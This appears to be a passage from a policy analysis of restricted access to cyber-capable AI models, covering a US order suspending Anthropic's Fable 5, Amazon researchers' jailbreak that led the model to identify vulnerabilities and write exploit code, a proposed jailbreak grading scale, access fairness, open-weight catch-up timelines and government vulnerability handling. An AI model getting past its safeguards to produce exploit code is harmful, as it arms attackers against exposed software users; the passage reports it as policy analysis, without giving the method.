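Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day as the letter, says the letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic's fuller account of June 30 says the government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon. The researchers had used a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, to get the model to identify several vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw. The first statement had mentioned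 only that the model identified minor, previously known flaws.

Most of the public explanation therefore comes from Anthropic. The government's statements are consistent with Anthropic's account but much less specific. Fortune (2026) quotes a late-June letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" on the risks and allowed it to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners".

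Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had given nobody a new ability. It tried the exploit demonstration on eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce it. If so, Fable 5 gave no extra help in that case, but the test doesn't show that the same trick would have failed with harder flaws, which only Mythos could exploit. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing center, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, and that the method exposed no Mythos-level abilities. An official who knew on June 12 only that somebody had got past the safeguards could not have been sure that those abilities were still protected.

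An export control was a poor fit for the danger because it separates people by nationality. An American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a hospital in an allied country could not. The order worked as a recall only because Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, and advised AI companies to consider whether they need to know their users' nationality.

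The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again from June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after it became unavailable. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming more often.

Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to propose a way to grade jailbreaks. It would score how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score very low on the first measure. An agreed scale might have let the two sides settle the matter in a day or two, if both trusted whoever did the scoring.

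### Whether restriction is fair, and to whom

The best argument for restriction is that a flaw repaired before attackers can find it does no harm. Restriction also lets a developer see what its users do and cut off those who misuse the model, which nobody can do with a downloaded one. It may slow copying too, because a model with fewer users produces fewer answers for rivals to copy. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, told a congressional committee in June that this kind of copying, called distillation, transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. If rivals publish their copy, anyone can misuse it.

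Restricting access to these models hurts the defenders left out. When Glasswing expanded, the vendor newsletter HaystackID wrote that "defenders outside it inherit the threat model without the tool." The first partners included some of the richest companies in the world, which already had large security teams. One reason to choose them was that a repair at Apple or Microsoft protects many people at once. But Meserole expects attackers with AI to do particular damage to small water utilities, clinics and local governments, which have little protection of their own.

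Smaller countries have a similar complaint. In *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, OpenAI lists NATO, ENISA, Ukraine's digital ministry and the cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland among those with access. All are allies or partners of the United States. Poland's response team used the models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software, and the company fixed them for users everywhere. Agencies in countries without access might have examined products that matter to them but that no American company would think to search. A grid operator whose government has poor relations with the United States also has little chance of getting Specialized Access, since American officials help review the applications.

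Outsiders cannot easily check the developers' judgment. On June 2, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities and that, as far as it knew, no one else had either. One week later it released Fable 5 to the public with what it called its strongest safeguards ever. The statement and the release can be consistent, because Fable 5's classifiers are meant to withhold those abilities, and US and British government testers had helped to attack the safeguards for weeks. But in June, outsiders still had to take Anthropic's word that the model behind Fable 5 was safe to sell with classifiers and unsafe to sell without them.

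Restricting a model also brings publicity, as critics such as Bruce Schneier have pointed out. AppSec Santa read OpenAI's change of policy as a sign that the industry now agrees about the danger, but OpenAI could equally have wanted the publicity. Both companies have delayed products they could have sold, so they probably believe the danger is real, though they probably welcome the publicity too.

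Much of this is an argument for widening access faster while still vetting users, and only a little of it is an argument for no vetting. An editorial in the Times Leader, a Pennsylvania newspaper, urges the White House to get such models to as many vetted defenders as possible while defenders still have an advantage. Tiers of access make this easier, because a maintainer who only wants to confirm a flaw needs less scrutiny than a team that tests power grids by attacking them.

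### How much time a head start buys

In July 2026, AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, open models would match it between August 7 and November 7, 2026. The table compares those dates with the dates on which different defenders got a Mythos model.

| Who got access | When | Head start over open-weight models |
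|---|---|---|
| About 50 Glasswing partners | April 7, for some a few weeks earlier | 4 to 7 months |
| About 150 more organizations | June 2 | 2 to 5 months |
| Customers of Anthropic's code scanner | August 21 | From two weeks late to 11 weeks early |
| Any approved organization or individual | October 6 | From two months late to one month early |

By this estimate, the guest book's maintainer could apply for the new tiers at about the time the thief could download a comparable model. She already had other options, including OpenAI's program, but the largest companies had the longest head start.

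The estimate could be wrong in either direction. AISI's comparison covered progress only up to February, before Mythos Preview appeared. Meserole told Congress that the newest models were in line with a long trend, which would make the old gap a fair guide. But Mythos Preview was so much better than its predecessor at writing exploits that open models might take longer to catch up. Anthropic forecast in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or 8 to 14 months from April.

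Whether several months are enough depends on who does the repairs. Four months is a long time for Mozilla, which repairs flaws quickly and whose browser mostly updates itself. Open-source maintainers had left most of the flaws in Anthropic's early reports unfixed after five months, so even seven months might not be enough for them. Restricting access alone therefore does the most for organizations that need it least, unless part of the time and money goes to helping those that are slow to repair flaws.

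Open models also need time to catch up with each new release. GPT-6 Cyber appeared on November 5, so if the gap stays the same, open models would match it between March and June 2027. Daybreak's members would have until then to find the vulnerabilities it can detect.

### What governments can require

American officials now test many of the strongest models before release, mostly because the developers let them. After the Fable 5 affair, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, staff to help with the tests, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for research. It linked these promises to a June 2 executive order on advanced AI. Such an order directs federal agencies and can't by itself create a general licensing requirement for companies.

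The June suspension shows that the government can act without the developer's consent. When it ended, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" suggests a licensing power, but the United States has no general licensing law for AI models. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence. Such a process would protect developers from sudden orders and the public from a government that relaxes its demands in private talks.

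In late September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face no legal penalty, only embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

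The European Union relies more on legal duties. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole European market or society. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how they can comply. Every developer who signs its safety chapter must assess four risks: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also define in advance which levels of risk they will accept and report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office.

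Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act are binding. Under the text adopted in 2024, the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, by demanding information, restricting a model or fining its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The developer still judges its own model first and doesn't need the Commission's approval to release it. The main difference from the American arrangement is that an official can later ask for the evidence and penalize the developer for an inadequate answer.

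### Flaws that a state keeps secret

Governments also look for vulnerabilities, and they don't always want them repaired. An intelligence agency can use a zero-day to read a foreign target's messages as long as the software's maker doesn't know about the flaw. Other users of the software remain exposed during that time.

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which software flaws to reveal. The White House published the process's charter in 2017. An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which passes it to the other agencies involved. Each can argue for telling the maker or for keeping the flaw secret. A board with members from the intelligence agencies and from departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security then tries to agree, and votes if it can't. It weighs the flaw's value for spying, law enforcement or military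 operations against how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do and how likely others are to find the flaw. If the board chooses disclosure, the government should normally tell the maker within seven working days. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders the case every year.

AI complicates two parts of this process, starting with the estimate of how likely others are to find the flaw. At the rate in RAND's study, about 6% a year, an agency that kept 50 flaws secret could expect others to find about three of them within a year. If widely available models raised the rate to a hypothetical 40%, others would find 20, and criminals might be using some of those before anyone noticed. Any large increase weakens the case for secrecy.

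The yearly review may also be too slow. Suppose the board keeps a flaw secret in January because only the best restricted model can find it. If open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind, anyone with one could find the flaw between May and August, well before the board looks at it again. A review after each major model release would make more sense than a yearly one.

The other pressure on the process is the number of flaws it may have to review. US intelligence officials reported that the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities through the process in 2023, but they didn't publish how many it kept. Anthropic alone sent open-source maintainers more than 5,000 reports in 2026. If agencies search with similar models, a committee that discusses flaws one at a time could fall behind, as the maintainers have, and nobody tells the software's maker about a flaw that is still waiting for a decision.

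Anthropic has agreed to take part in a vulnerability clearinghouse that the June 2 executive order established across several agencies. The company's announcement doesn't explain what the agencies may do with unrepaired flaws they learn about there. They couldn't keep a flaw secret from a software maker that Anthropic had already told, but they could exploit it until their target received the patch. Requiring the agencies to use flaws from the clearinghouse only for defense would remove that temptation and give companies in other countries a reason to contribute.
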